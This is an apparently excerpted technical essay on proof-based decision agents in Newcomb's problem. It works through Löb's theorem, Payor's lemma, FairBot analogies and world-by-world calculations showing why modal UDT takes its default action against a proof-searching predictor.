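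The predictor can fail to predict that a player with a halting oracle will one-box. A trusting player, for example, one-boxes unless PA proves that the opaque box is empty. Such a proof would show that PA doesn't prove A1. Since an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including A1, the proof would also show that PA is consistent, which a consistent PA can't prove. So if PA is consistent, no such proof exists and the player one-boxes. But A1 is equivalent to the consistency of PA (¬□⊥), so PA can't prove A1 either. The predictor therefore finds no proof of A1 and leaves the box empty, and the trusting player gets $0.

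If PA is sound, this is the only kind of mistake the predictor makes. A player can guard against it by one-boxing only when it has found a suitable proof, and there is more than one choice of what to prove.

### Agent M proves that one-boxing brings the million

Agent M one-boxes if and only if it proves that one-boxing brings the million:

```
M():
    if PA proves "M() = one-box implies the box is full":  return one-box
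    otherwise:                                             return two-box
```

In symbols, A1 ↔ □(A1→F). This is what remains of modal UDT if we keep only its search for "A1 implies $1,000,000" and make two-boxing the default. The same pair of formulas, with M as one cooperator and the predictor as the other, is the first construction in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*. PA can reason about M as follows:

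1. A1 ↔ □(A1→F), from M's code.
2. □(A1→F) → □□(A1→F), because PA can verify any proof that exists.
3. □□(A1→F) → □A1, from one half of line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
4. A1 → □A1, from lines 1, 2 and 3.
5. A1 → F, from line 4 and the predictor's code.
6. □(A1→F), from line 5 by necessitation.
7. A1, from lines 1 and 6.
8. F, from lines 5 and 7.

So M one-boxes and gets $1,000,000.

The main step is deriving line 4. M one-boxes only if a certain proof exists. If it does, PA can verify that proof and, using M's code, prove that M one-boxes. M therefore can't one-box without the predictor detecting it. *Some constructions* describes such an agent as cooperating only in ways that are "legible" to the other side.

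The derivation doesn't cite Löb's theorem, but M's own action appears in the statement that M tries to prove, and this self-reference is most of what the theorem needs. Near its end, *Some constructions* proves the theorem using a sentence X built like M, with X ↔ □(X→φ). Suppose PA proves □φ→φ. As in line 4, X implies □X. X also implies □(X→φ), and together these give □φ, hence φ. So PA proves X→φ, which makes X true, and φ follows. The post aimed to find something more general than Löb's theorem, but it acknowledges that the mechanism resembles the theorem after all.

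### Agent L proves that the box is full

Agent L doesn't consider what one-boxing would lead to. It one-boxes if and only if it proves that the opaque box is full:

```
L():
    if PA proves "the box is full":  return one-box
    otherwise:                       return two-box
```

In symbols, A1 ↔ □F. Here the derivation does need Löb's theorem:

1. A1 ↔ □F, from L's code.
2. F ↔ □A1, from the predictor's code.
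3. □F ↔ □□A1, from line 2 by necessitation and distribution.
4. A1 ↔ □□A1, from lines 1 and 3.
5. □A1 → □□A1, because PA can verify any proof that exists.
6. □A1 → A1, from lines 4 and 5.
7. A1, from line 6 by Löb's theorem.
8. F, from line 7 by necessitation and line 2.

L also one-boxes and gets $1,000,000, but the argument starts from the converse implication. For M, PA first proves A1→□A1, which means that if M one-boxes, the predictor will predict it. For L, PA first proves □A1→A1, which means that the predictor will fill the box only if L one-boxes. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A1.

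### Why the searches don't deadlock

L's success is hard to believe at first, because L and the predictor seem to be waiting for each other. L one-boxes only if it finds a proof that the box is full, and the box is full only if the predictor finds a proof that L one-boxes. It seems that both searches must fail, leaving L with $1,000. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes the same impression of infinite regress when two FairBots meet, and calls the theorem that they cooperate deeply surprising.

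Both programs search the same list of PA proofs, and neither runs the other or has to wait for it to finish. Which proofs are on the list doesn't depend on how far either program has searched. The list includes proofs of A1 and F, so an ordinary program without an oracle would eventually reach both by checking one proof after another.

The deadlock, in which A1 and F are both false and PA proves neither, can't occur, even though both programs would be behaving as their code requires. We can't stipulate what PA proves, and since it proves line 6, it must also prove A1. Otherwise PA together with A2 would be a consistent theory that proves its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem forbids.

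The same result follows from the chain of worlds. If the deadlock occurred, there would be a lowest world at which L two-boxes. But L two-boxes at a world only if F fails at some lower world, and F fails there only if L two-boxes at a world lower still. So there is no lowest such world, and L one-boxes at every world in the chain.

The argument is also not circular, because the derivation assumes neither A1 nor □A1. It uses only the conditional □A1→A1, which PA proves from the two programs' code. Accepting □φ→φ usually means trusting PA about φ, but no trust is needed here because L is built to act on the proof. *Comparing Payor and Löb* describes the trick in general terms: if we provably arrange for some desirable x to happen whenever it is provable, then x happens.

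The same trick works when x is undesirable, as it did for the programs that defect when they find a proof of defection. In a comment on *Comparing Payor and Löb*, a reader calls a disposition like theirs harmful fatalism.

### L and the predictor as a pair of FairBots

FairBot, the program of Barasz and colleagues that cooperates if and only if it proves that its opponent cooperates, has the same structure as both L and the predictor. L one-boxes if it proves that the predictor has filled the box, and the predictor fills the box if it proves that L one-boxes. With "one-box" and "fill" in place of "cooperate", the formulas are those of two FairBots:

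| | FairBot against FairBot | L against the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One side's rule | B1 ↔ □B2 | A1 ↔ □F |
| The other side's rule | B2 ↔ □B1 | F ↔ □A1 |
| What PA proves by Löb's theorem | B1 and B2 | A1 and F |

Barasz and colleagues call such a pair of rules a "Löbian circle". Levine says that Duclaux and colleagues have since formalized this kind of game theory in the proof checker Lean, with an automated pipeline that generates the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

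The comparison also explains why the trusting player gets nothing from a predictor that uses FairBot's rule. L one-boxes only if it finds a proof, just as FairBot cooperates only if it finds one. The trusting player instead needs a proof to two-box, and one-boxes if it finds none. It therefore one-boxes, but PA cannot prove that it does, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Likewise, M and L never get $0, regardless of how the box gets filled. If L one-boxes, PA has proved that the box is full, so it is full. If M one-boxes, PA has proved "A1 implies F", and A1 is true, so the box is full.

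The analogy is limited because the predictor, unlike FairBot's opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, has no payoffs of its own. That opponent would do better to defect if FairBot still cooperated. The predictor is a rule for filling a box, so whether L should one-box against it depends only on L's winnings.

### When M needs Löb's theorem too

M's short derivation relies on two details of the setup. Without either of them, M still one-boxes, but only through Löb's theorem.

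M one-boxes only if it finds its proof. If PA could prove only that M one-boxes when it finds the proof, and M might also one-box for some unrelated reason, PA could no longer infer that the predictor will notice whenever M one-boxes. *Some constructions* describes this as a flaw of the design, but it affects the derivation and not M's choice. Suppose PA proves A1. PA can verify this proof, so it proves F, that the predictor fills the box. Since F then holds whatever M does, PA also proves "A1 implies F". M finds that proof and one-boxes. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □A1→A1 and, by Löb's theorem, A1.

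The other detail is that the predictor searches only for proofs of one-boxing. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* has a predictor that searches for proofs of either action:

```
two_sided_predictor():
    for every proof in PA, in order:
        if it proves "player() = one-box":  fill the box and stop
        if it proves "player() = two-box":  leave the box empty and stop
    if there is no such proof:              leave the box empty
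```

If PA is consistent, it doesn't prove both A1 and A2, so the order of the proofs makes no difference and this two-sided predictor fills the same boxes as the one-sided predictor. But PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule out that a proof of A2 comes before the first proof of A1. In that case, the predictor would leave the box empty even though A1 is provable. So F ↔ □A1 is no longer a theorem of PA, and M's step from □A1 to F fails.

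The Löbian argument survives for both agents. Suppose A1 has a proof.

- If no proof of A2 comes earlier, the predictor fills the box. PA can confirm this by checking the finitely many earlier proofs, so PA proves F.
- If a proof of A2 does come earlier, PA proves both A1 and A2. It is then inconsistent and proves everything, including F.

PA therefore proves F in either case. L one-boxes when PA proves F, and so does M, because "A1 implies F" follows from F. PA can formalize this whole argument, so for both agents it proves □A1→A1, and by Löb's theorem it also proves A1.

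The argument doesn't cover every player. A copycat, for example, consults the oracle to find out what the predictor did, and one-boxes if and only if the box is full. Against the one-sided predictor, this gives A1 ↔ □A1, which is Henkin's sentence, so the copycat one-boxes. Against the two-sided predictor, a proof that the copycat will make either choice would lead it to make that choice. Both outcomes are therefore consistent with the setup, and which one occurs can depend on the order in which the predictor goes through the proofs. The copycat acts on whether the box is full, whereas L acts on whether PA proves that it is. In the second case above, the box is empty but PA proves that it is full, so L one-boxes and the copycat doesn't.

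### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem is one way to get from a self-supporting condition to an action. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* uses another, a lemma due to James Payor:

Payor's lemma. If PA proves □(□x→x)→x, then PA proves x.

To apply it to Newcomb's problem, let agent P one-box if and only if it proves □A1→A1. In other words, P one-boxes if it can prove that the predictor won't fill its box by mistake. PA then reasons:

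1. A1 → (□A1→A1), a tautology.
2. □A1 → □(□A1→A1), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □(□A1→A1) → A1, from P's code.
4. □A1 → A1, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□A1→A1), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. A1, from lines 3 and 5.

Line 4, □A1→A1, is where L's derivation uses Löb's theorem. P doesn't need the theorem because it searches for a proof of line 4 itself. PA proves line 4, so P one-boxes. L could find the same proof but wouldn't act on it, because L is searching for a proof that the box is full.

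*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains the proof by reading □x→x as trustworthiness, where x stands for "everyone in the group cooperates". A group is trustworthy if it cooperates whenever it verifies that it will. The lemma states that a group that cooperates on the basis of verified trustworthiness does cooperate. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation* proves a version for three agents with different proof systems in about six lines of logic, compared with about eighteen for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem.

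The lemma's proof also assumes less about □. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that it uses only necessitation and distribution, without □φ→□□φ or an auxiliary self-referential sentence. This could matter for agents that assign probabilities to statements instead of proving them. *Comparing Payor and Löb* argues that Löb's theorem can't carry over to such agents, because an agent can be confident that its belief about x is accurate while thinking x very unlikely. Payor's lemma looks more promising for these agents, although the post doesn't develop a general decision procedure. For provability in PA, the two results have equivalent premises, so the lemma gives a simpler proof but no new theorems.

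P has a serious defect as a player, because the statement it tries to prove doesn't mention the box. If a machine that always leaves the box empty replaced the predictor, lines 1 to 6 would still hold, and P would one-box and get $0. *Some constructions* describes a better player, which one-boxes if and only if it proves □A1→F, "if PA proves that I one-box, then the box is full". Against the proof-searching predictor, this statement is half of the predictor's code, so the player finds a proof at once and one-boxes. Against the machine that leaves the box empty, a proof of □A1→F would amount to a proof that PA is consistent, so the player doesn't find one and two-boxes. A comment on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation* shows in general that an agent of this type cooperates only if PA proves that its partner does.

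### The payout that M and L never look for

Suppose a different machine fills the box for everyone. PA proves F, so L one-boxes. PA also proves "A1 implies F", so M one-boxes too. Each gets $1,000,000 and leaves behind $1,000 that it could have taken at no risk. L's rule looks especially odd here, because a two-boxer would want exactly this proof that the box is full before taking both.

FairBot has the same weakness. It cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates unconditionally, although FairBot would gain by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think this is a fault, and that calling it kindness anthropomorphizes the programs. In their example, a cold virus could count as a CooperateBot because it doesn't mutate into something that puts its host in hospital. They note that people with colds don't feel obliged to repay the virus by infecting their friends.

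M and L miss the extra $1,000 because neither searches for a proof that an action yields $1,001,000. Against the proof-searching predictor, the same omission gets them the million. PA proves that M and L one-box, so it also proves the spurious "A2 implies $1,001,000", but neither agent looks for that proof. Suppose a player looked for it first. If PA proved that this player one-boxes, the player would find the spurious proof and two-box. A sound PA therefore can't prove that the player one-boxes, so the predictor leaves the box empty. Modal UDT starts its search with $1,001,000, and against this predictor it takes its default action.

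## Why modal UDT falls back on its default action

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares used a computer program to find that modal UDT takes its default action, whatever that is, in Newcomb's problem with the proof-searching predictor. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff had written the program to compute whether two agents such as FairBot cooperate, and Barasz and colleagues had used it to check their theorems. In February 2015, Fallenstein and Soares extended it to compute what modal UDT does in a given decision problem.

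They had earlier convinced themselves of a different result at a whiteboard. When the program's output contradicted this, they rechecked their proof and found a mistake. They then proved the program's answer by hand. Fallenstein announced the answer with a warning that they had written the code quickly, and left the proof for later.

It hadn't been obvious that a program could do this. *A primer on provability logic*, which Fallenstein wrote some months earlier, notes that deciding which formulas GL proves is PSPACE-complete. That makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, so it may take far too long. The primer leaves open whether the methods that worked for FairBot would also work for UDT. They do, and this problem is small enough to work out by hand.

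### The eight searches

There are four payouts and two actions, so modal UDT searches for up to eight proofs. We assume it tries one-boxing before two-boxing for each payout. Some of the sentences it tries to prove can be simplified, because each payout is possible with only one of the actions. For example, only a two-boxer can get $1,001,000, so "A1 implies $1,001,000" is equivalent to "the agent doesn't one-box".

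| Order | The agent searches for a proof of | Which is equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 implies $1,001,000 | A2 |
| 2 | A2 implies $1,001,000 | A2 → F |
| 3 | A1 implies $1,000,000 | A1 → F |
| 4 | A2 implies $1,000,000 | A1 |
| 5 | A1 implies $1,000 | A2 |
| 6 | A2 implies $1,000 | A2 → ¬F |
| 7 | A1 implies $0 | A1 → ¬F |
| 8 | A2 implies $0 | A1 |

The predictor makes one search of its own, for a proof of A1.

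### The calculation, world by world

A sentence counts as provable at a world if it holds at every lower world. So "A1 implies $1,000,000" is provable at a world if the agent got $1,000,000 at every lower world where it one-boxed. If it never one-boxed at a lower world, the sentence is provable for lack of a counterexample. The following procedure fills in the worlds from the bottom up:

```
history = empty list
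for world = 0, 1, 2, ...:
    box = full if every action in history is "one-box", otherwise empty
    action = default
    for each payout u, from best to worst:
        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if every world in history with action a paid u:
                action = a, and stop searching
    payout = what this action earns with this box
    add (action, box, payout) to history
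```

For modal UDT against the proof-searching predictor, it gives:

| World | First successful search | Action | Opaque box | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A1 implies $1,001,000 | one-box | full | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | A2 implies $1,001,000 | two-box | full | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | A2 implies $1,001,000 | two-box | empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | A1 implies $1,000,000 | one-box | empty | $0 |
| 4 and above | none | default | empty | $1,000 or $0 |

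World 0 has no lower worlds, so everything is provable there. The agent's first search succeeds, so the agent one-boxes. The predictor's search also succeeds, so the box is full.

At world 1 the only earlier case is world 0, where the agent one-boxed and got $1,000,000, which is a counterexample to "A1 implies $1,001,000". There is no earlier case of two-boxing, so "A2 implies $1,001,000" is provable and the agent two-boxes. The predictor also checks only world 0, where the agent one-boxed, so it fills the box and the agent gets $1,001,000.

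At world 2, the agent has two-boxed only once before, at world 1, where it got $1,001,000. The proof is therefore still available, and the agent two-boxes again. This time the box is empty, because world 1 is a counterexample to A1. World 1 remains a counterexample at every higher world, so the box stays empty.

At world 3, both searches for a proof that an action yields $1,001,000 fail, because one-boxing paid less than that at world 0 and two-boxing paid only $1,000 at world 2. The agent then searches for a proof of "A1 implies $1,000,000". This search succeeds because the only earlier world where the agent one-boxed is world 0, and it received $1,000,000 there. The agent therefore one-boxes at world 3, but the box is empty.

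One-boxing pays $1,000,000 at world 0 and $0 at world 3, while two-boxing pays $1,001,000 at world 1 and $1,000 at world 2. Neither action implies the same payout at all four worlds, so at world 4 all eight searches fail and the agent takes its default action.

Nothing changes after that, because the procedure only checks which combinations of action and box have occurred at lower worlds, not how often. Once a world repeats an earlier combination, the next world has the same set of combinations below it, and so does every world after that. There are only four combinations, so any agent of this kind settles by world 4. Modal UDT goes through all four, so it takes as long as possible to settle.

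The value a sentence settles on is its truth value in arithmetic, so the real agent takes its default action and the real box is empty. The agent gets $1,000 if the default is two-boxing and $0 if the default is one-boxing. PA+4 can prove all of this because it excludes worlds 0 to 3.

Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, said that modal UDT obviously gives the right answer when every action provably implies some outcome. In this case, neither action provably implies an outcome.

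### The same result without worlds

One can also rule out the eight proofs directly, assuming that PA is sound.

- "A1 implies $1,001,000". As with the simulating predictor, the agent would one-box on finding a proof that it doesn't, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The same argument excludes "A1 implies $1,000".
- "A2 implies $1,001,000". If PA proved this, the agent would two-box, and since PA is sound, the box would be full. But the predictor fills the box only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes, which would be false.
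- "A2 implies $1,000,000" and "A2 implies $0". Each amounts to A1. If PA proved A1, it would also prove "A2 implies $1,001,000", which the previous case excludes.
- "A1 implies $1,000,000". If PA proved this, the agent would one-box, and since PA is sound, the box would be full. PA would therefore prove A1, which the previous case excludes.

Two sentences remain, "A2 implies $1,000" and "A1 implies $0". The box is empty, so two-boxing gets $1,000 and one-boxing gets $0. Both sentences are therefore true, and PA's soundness doesn't rule out proofs of them. We still have to show that PA can't prove them.

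- "A2 implies $1,000" states that if the agent two-boxes, the box is empty. Turned around, it states that if the box is full, the agent one-boxes. In symbols this is □A1→A1. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it proves A1, and it doesn't.
- "A1 implies $0" would be false if PA were inconsistent. In that case the agent's first search would succeed, it would one-box, and the box would be full. PA can verify this from the two programs' code. If it also proved "A1 implies $0", it would have proved that it is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem it can't.

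Löb's theorem affects what modal UDT does here by stopping the agent from proving that two-boxing brings $1,000, but it doesn't get the agent the million. An agent whose default is two-boxing takes both boxes because it has failed to prove anything about either action, not because it has proved that taking both is better.

### Where the Löbian argument goes wrong

Fallenstein didn't say what the whiteboard result had been. There is, however, a tempting argument that modal UDT one-boxes:

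1. Suppose PA proves A1.
2. Then the predictor fills the box, and PA can verify this, so PA proves F.
3. PA therefore proves "A1 implies $1,000,000".
4. The agent finds this proof and one-boxes.
5. So □A1→A1. PA can carry out steps 1 to 4, so by Löb's theorem it proves A1.

The same reasoning is correct for agent M, which one-boxes if and only if it proves that one-boxing brings the million, but step 4 is wrong for modal UDT. The proof of "A1 implies $1,000,000" would exist, but the agent would never look for it, because it would first find the spurious proof of "A2 implies $1,001,000" and two-box.

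The correct conclusion from step 1 is nearly the opposite of □A1→A1. If PA proves A1, then the agent two-boxes unless PA is inconsistent. Inconsistency is an exception because PA would then also prove "A1 implies $1,001,000", the one sentence the agent tries even earlier. In the table, world 0 is this exception and world 1 is the usual case, where PA proves A1, the box is full, and the agent takes both boxes.

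The agent never acts on a spurious proof, because at world 4 and above it finds no proofs at all. But because it would act on one if it found one, PA cannot prove A1 if PA is sound. An agent like this can never get more than $1,000 with this predictor.

### What M can prove about itself and modal UDT can't

M's shorter derivation, which doesn't use Löb's theorem, rests on A1→□A1. This holds for M because its one-boxing depends only on whether a proof exists, and PA can verify such a proof. The derivation isn't available to modal UDT, even though modal UDT looks for the same proof as M.

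When modal UDT one-boxes because it has proved A1→F, three things have to be true:

- PA doesn't prove "A1 implies $1,001,000".
- PA doesn't prove "A2 implies $1,001,000".
- PA proves "A1 implies $1,000,000".

PA can prove the last of these in the same way as for M. It can't prove that the other two searches fail, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. So PA can prove that the agent would find its proof if it reached that search, but not that it reaches it. The step from A1 to □A1 therefore fails, and so does the rest of M's derivation.

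This happens at world 3, where the agent has found its proof that one-boxing brings the million, and it one-boxes. M would get the million here, but the predictor can't rule out that modal UDT stopped at an earlier search and took both boxes, as it did at worlds 1 and 2, so modal UDT's box is empty. One-boxing and getting an empty box is a counterexample to "A1 implies $1,000,000", so from world 4 on, the proof that the agent acted on no longer exists.

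*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes the general difficulty, which is that modal UDT's later searches can't assume that the proof systems used in its earlier searches are consistent. The post uses a modified agent that moves to a stronger proof system after each failed search.

Modal UDT's one-boxing against the simulating predictor also depends on two failed searches, and PA can't prove that it one-boxes there either. The lack of a proof does no harm, because the simulating predictor doesn't need one.

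### Adding an explicit chicken rule

Modal UDT's chicken rule is only implicit. Suppose we write an explicit one into its code. Before the eight searches, the agent now checks whether PA proves that it won't one-box, and if so, it one-boxes. Otherwise, it does the same for two-boxing.

This doesn't change the agent's action at any world, because any proof that triggers the explicit rule would have led the agent to the same action through the implicit one. From world 4 on, the agent still takes its default action.

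The order in which the chicken rule considers the actions matters here too. If it considers two-boxing first, the agent two-boxes at world 0, one-boxes at world 1, two-boxes at world 2, and one-boxes from world 3 on. The box is full at world 0 and empty at every later world, and the agent ends up with $0 whatever its default action is.

The 2011 agent from *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* can't win the million from this predictor either. If it considers one-boxing first, it acts the same as modal UDT at worlds 0, 1 and 2. At world 3 it looks for a payout that follows from two-boxing. Two-boxing paid $1,001,000 at world 1 and $1,000 at world 2, so no single payout follows, and the agent gives up at world 3 and every higher world.

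### Trying two-boxing first

Against the simulating predictor, the order in which modal UDT tries the two actions made no difference to what it did. Here it does. If the agent tries two-boxing first for each payout, the calculation gives:

| World | First successful search | Action | Opaque box | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A2 implies $1,001,000 | two-box | full | $1,001,000 |
| 1 | A2 implies $1,001,000 | two-box | empty | $1,000 |
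| 2 | A1 implies $1,001,000 | one-box | empty | $0 |
| 3 and above | A1 implies $0 | one-box | empty | $0 |

This agent never reaches its default action. In its last search it finds a proof that one-boxing brings $0, and it one-boxes.

Suppose the box is full. Then PA proves A1, so it also proves "A2 implies $1,001,000". This agent looks for a proof of that sentence before any other, so it two-boxes. Therefore, if the agent one-boxes, the box must be empty.

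When the agent tries one-boxing first, PA can't complete this proof. If PA were inconsistent, the agent would first find a proof of "A1 implies $1,001,000", so it would one-box, and the box would be full. This is world 0 of the original table, the only world in it where one-boxing pays $1,000,000. Without world 0, the original agent would also prove that one-boxing brings $0.

The agent takes an action that provably leads to the worst possible outcome because it has no proof about two-boxing, which paid $1,001,000 at world 0 and $1,000 at world 1. Modal UDT takes its default action only when it can't prove a payout for any action. If we remove the two searches for $0, the agent takes its default action from world 3 on, and earns $1,000 if that default is two-boxing. The searches aren't worth making, since the agent can't do worse than $0 without them.

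Fallenstein's announcement didn't specify which action the agent tried first. The answer "whatever its default action was" is right for an agent that tries one-boxing first. The definition of modal UDT also leaves the choice of default open. The code in *From halting oracles to modal logic* uses the first action on the list as the default. With that default, modal UDT gets $0 from this predictor whichever action it tries first.

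### Deleting the searches for $1,001,000

Suppose instead that we take $1,001,000 off the agent's list and let it try one-boxing first again. It now searches first for a proof of "A1 implies $1,000,000". At world 0 the search succeeds, so the agent one-boxes and the box is full. At world 1 the only earlier case is world 0, where the agent one-boxed and got $1,000,000, so the search succeeds again and the box is full. The same thing happens at every later world, so PA proves A1, the predictor finds the proof, and the agent gets the $1,000,000.

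The tempting argument above is correct for this agent. If PA proves A1, it also proves "A1 implies $1,000,000", and the agent looks for that proof first, so it one-boxes. PA therefore proves □A1→A1, and by Löb's theorem it proves A1. So the claim that Löb's theorem makes modal UDT one-box against a proof-searching predictor is true of the agent without the top payout, as it is of M and L, but false of modal UDT with all four payouts on its list.

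Deleting only the search for "A2 implies $1,001,000" has the same effect as deleting both searches, because a proof of "A1 implies $1,001,000" would lead the agent to one-box anyway. If we instead delete only the search for "A1 implies $1,001,000", the agent again one-boxes and gets an empty box.

The repair is fragile in other ways. These are the results if we combine it with the earlier changes:

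| Agent without the searches for $1,001,000 | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above | Actual payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing first | one-box, full | one-box, full | one-box, full | one-box, full | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxing first | two-box, full | one-box, empty | one-box, empty | one-box, empty | $0 |
| One-boxing first, with an explicit chicken rule | one-box, full | two-box, full | one-box, empty | default, empty | $1,000 or $0 |

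When two-boxing comes first, the agent begins by looking for a proof of "A2 implies $1,000,000". Any proof of A1 would yield one, so the agent would two-box if PA proved that it one-boxes, and the Löbian argument fails as it did for the original agent. With an explicit chicken rule, the agent again two-boxes whenever PA is consistent and proves A1. The original agent already behaved this way, so adding the rule did not reduce its payoff, but here the rule costs the agent the $1,000,000.

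Deleting a payout also needs a justification. Once the searches for $1,001,000 are gone and the agent tries one-boxing first, PA proves that it one-boxes, and hence that it doesn't get $1,001,000. The deletion is therefore harmless, but this proof works only because we made the deletion. PA can't prove that the original agent doesn't get $1,001,000, since that agent gets exactly that amount at world 1. Against the machine that fills the box for everyone, the original agent would prove that two-boxing brings $1,001,000 and would two-box, while the agent with the shorter list would one-box, as M and L do.

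## When agent and predictor use different axioms

Modal UDT doesn't get the million when it and the predictor both search for proofs in PA. This may be because they use the same system. PA can't prove its own consistency, so neither program can prove that the other's axioms are consistent. Giving one of them a stronger system might fix this. To test this, suppose the agent searches in PA+k and the predictor in PA+p, where k and p are any two numbers. The predictor's rule becomes F ↔ □ₚA1.

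In the chain of worlds, a search in PA+n checks only worlds n and above. At worlds 0 through n it has nothing to check, so every search in PA+n succeeds there.

### M and L still get the million

Agent L one-boxes if and only if it proves that the box is full. With mixed axioms, PA can reason about it as follows:

1. A1 ↔ □ₖF, from L's code.
2. F ↔ □ₚA1, from the predictor's code.
3. □A1 → □ₚA1, because PA+p includes all of PA's axioms.
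4. □A1 → F, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □□A1 → □F, from line 4 by necessitation and distribution.
6. □A1 → □F, from line 5, because PA can verify any proof that exists.
7. □F → □ₖF, because PA+k includes all of PA's axioms.
8. □A1 → A1, from lines 1, 6 and 7.
9. A1, from line 8 by Löb's theorem.
10. F, from lines 4 and 9 by necessitation.

Agent M one-boxes if and only if it proves that one-boxing brings the million, and again it doesn't need Löb's theorem:

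1. A1 ↔ □ₖ(A1→F), from M's code.
2. □ₖ(A1→F) → □□ₖ(A1→F), because PA can verify that a proof in PA+k exists.
3. A1 → □A1, from lines 1 and 2.
4. A1 → F, from line 3, because PA+p proves whatever PA proves.
5. A1, because PA has now proved A1→F, so PA+k proves it too.
6. F, from lines 4 and 5.

In each derivation, one system must verify proofs written in another. For L, lines 4 to 6 establish inside PA, and so inside PA+k, that the predictor's search in PA+p succeeds. For M, line 2 establishes inside PA, and so inside PA+p, that M's search in PA+k succeeds. Neither step requires one system to prove the other's axioms. Whether a given text is a correct proof in PA+k can be checked mechanically, and PA can prove the result of that check for every k, although it can't prove the axioms that PA+k adds. M one-boxes because a proof exists, whether or not the proof's conclusion is true, so the predictor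 only has to verify that the proof exists.

Barasz and colleagues make the same point about FairBots. Two FairBots with different proof systems still cooperate if the systems have a suitable common part. Löb's theorem must hold for the common part, and both systems must prove everything the common part proves. The common part must also be able to prove that both systems do this. The full systems can contradict each other. In their example, one FairBot searches in PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", and the other searches in PA+1, which includes the axiom that PA is consistent. PA is the common part, and the two cooperate.

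L can therefore use the axiom "PA is inconsistent" and still win the million from a predictor that uses PA+1. But it loses its guarantee of never getting $0, which depended on sound axioms. When a machine fills the box if and only if PA is inconsistent, this version of L proves that the box is full, one-boxes, and gets nothing.

### Modal UDT still takes its default action

Let modal UDT try one-boxing first, as before, and let q be the larger of k+1 and p. The calculation by worlds gives:

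| World | Action | Opaque box | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to k | one-box | full | $1,000,000 |
| k+1 to q | two-box | full | $1,001,000 |
| q+1 | two-box | empty | $1,000 |
| q+2 | one-box | empty | $0 |
| q+3 and above | default | empty | $1,000 or $0 |

Up to world k, the agent's first search succeeds because it has nothing to check. At world k+1 the agent has a counterexample to "A1 implies $1,001,000" but no case of two-boxing to check, so it finds "A2 implies $1,001,000" and two-boxes. It keeps two-boxing as long as the box stays full. The predictor leaves the box empty once it has a case of two-boxing to check, at world q+1. After that, the agent stops finding proofs in the same way as when both programs use PA (k = p = 0).

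From some world on, the agent takes its default action whether or not its axioms match the predictor's. Stronger axioms on either side only make this start at a later world. It starts at world 103 if the agent uses PA and the predictor uses PA+100, and at world 104 if the two are swapped.

We can also explain the empty box without using worlds. If the predictor had found a proof of A1 in PA+p, the agent's system could check that this proof exists and so prove that the box is full. As in the case where the axioms match, the agent would then two-box, and PA+p would have proved something false. The agent can check the predictor's proof without accepting the predictor's axioms. This ability lets L one-box, but modal UDT would use it to two-box.

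An agent in PA+100 can prove that PA is consistent, but that isn't enough to prove that two-boxing brings $1,000 against a PA predictor. For that, the agent needs □A1→A1, which means that if PA proves that this agent one-boxes, then the agent does one-box. PA+100 can't prove this because it doesn't exclude world 101. At world 101, PA is consistent and "the agent one-boxes" is provable in PA, because the agent one-boxes at worlds 0 to 100, yet the agent two-boxes. PA+102 excludes world 101, but an agent using PA+102 first two-boxes at world 103, which PA+102 doesn't exclude.

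On many other problems, extra axioms help modal UDT. Suppose one action wins if PA is consistent and the other wins if it isn't. An agent searching in PA+1 can prove that the first action wins, which an agent searching in PA can't do. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a general theorem for problems whose outcome provably depends only on the action taken. On these problems, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival agent definable in provability logic, provided that modal UDT's system can prove which action the rival takes and what it gets. A comment on the post adds that a strong enough consistency axiom always makes these proofs possible.

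The theorem's proof applies the rival's result to modal UDT. If the rival gets $1,000,000 by one-boxing, and only the action matters, then modal UDT can prove that it would get the same by one-boxing. This step fails with a proof-searching predictor, because the contents of the box depend on what PA proves about the particular player. PA proves that a program with one-boxing built in gets the million, but this doesn't imply that modal UDT would get it by one-boxing.

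All the systems PA+k are sound. If modal UDT instead searches in the unsound system PA plus "PA is inconsistent", it two-boxes and gets $1,000 against a PA predictor, whatever its default action, just as it does against the simulating predictor.

### An agent that adds an axiom after each failure

Escalating modal UDT moves up one system after each failed search:

```
agent():
    n = 0
    for each outcome u, from best to worst:
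        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if PA+n proves "agent() = a implies universe() = u", return a
            n = n + 1
    return the default action
```

With four payouts and two actions, the eight searches use PA, PA+1, and so on up to PA+7. According to a comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, later searches use stronger systems because these include the consistency of the earlier ones, so they should be able to prove that the earlier searches found nothing.

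Against a predictor that uses PA, the calculation gives:

| World | First successful search | System | Action | Opaque box | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A1 implies $1,001,000 | PA | one-box | full | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | A2 implies $1,001,000 | PA+1 | two-box | full | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | A2 implies $1,001,000 | PA+1 | two-box | empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | A1 implies $1,000,000 | PA+2 | one-box | empty | $0 |
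| 4 | A2 implies $1,000,000 | PA+3 | two-box | empty | $1,000 |
| 5 | A1 implies $1,000 | PA+4 | one-box | empty | $0 |
| 6 and above | A2 implies $1,000 | PA+5 | two-box | empty | $1,000 |

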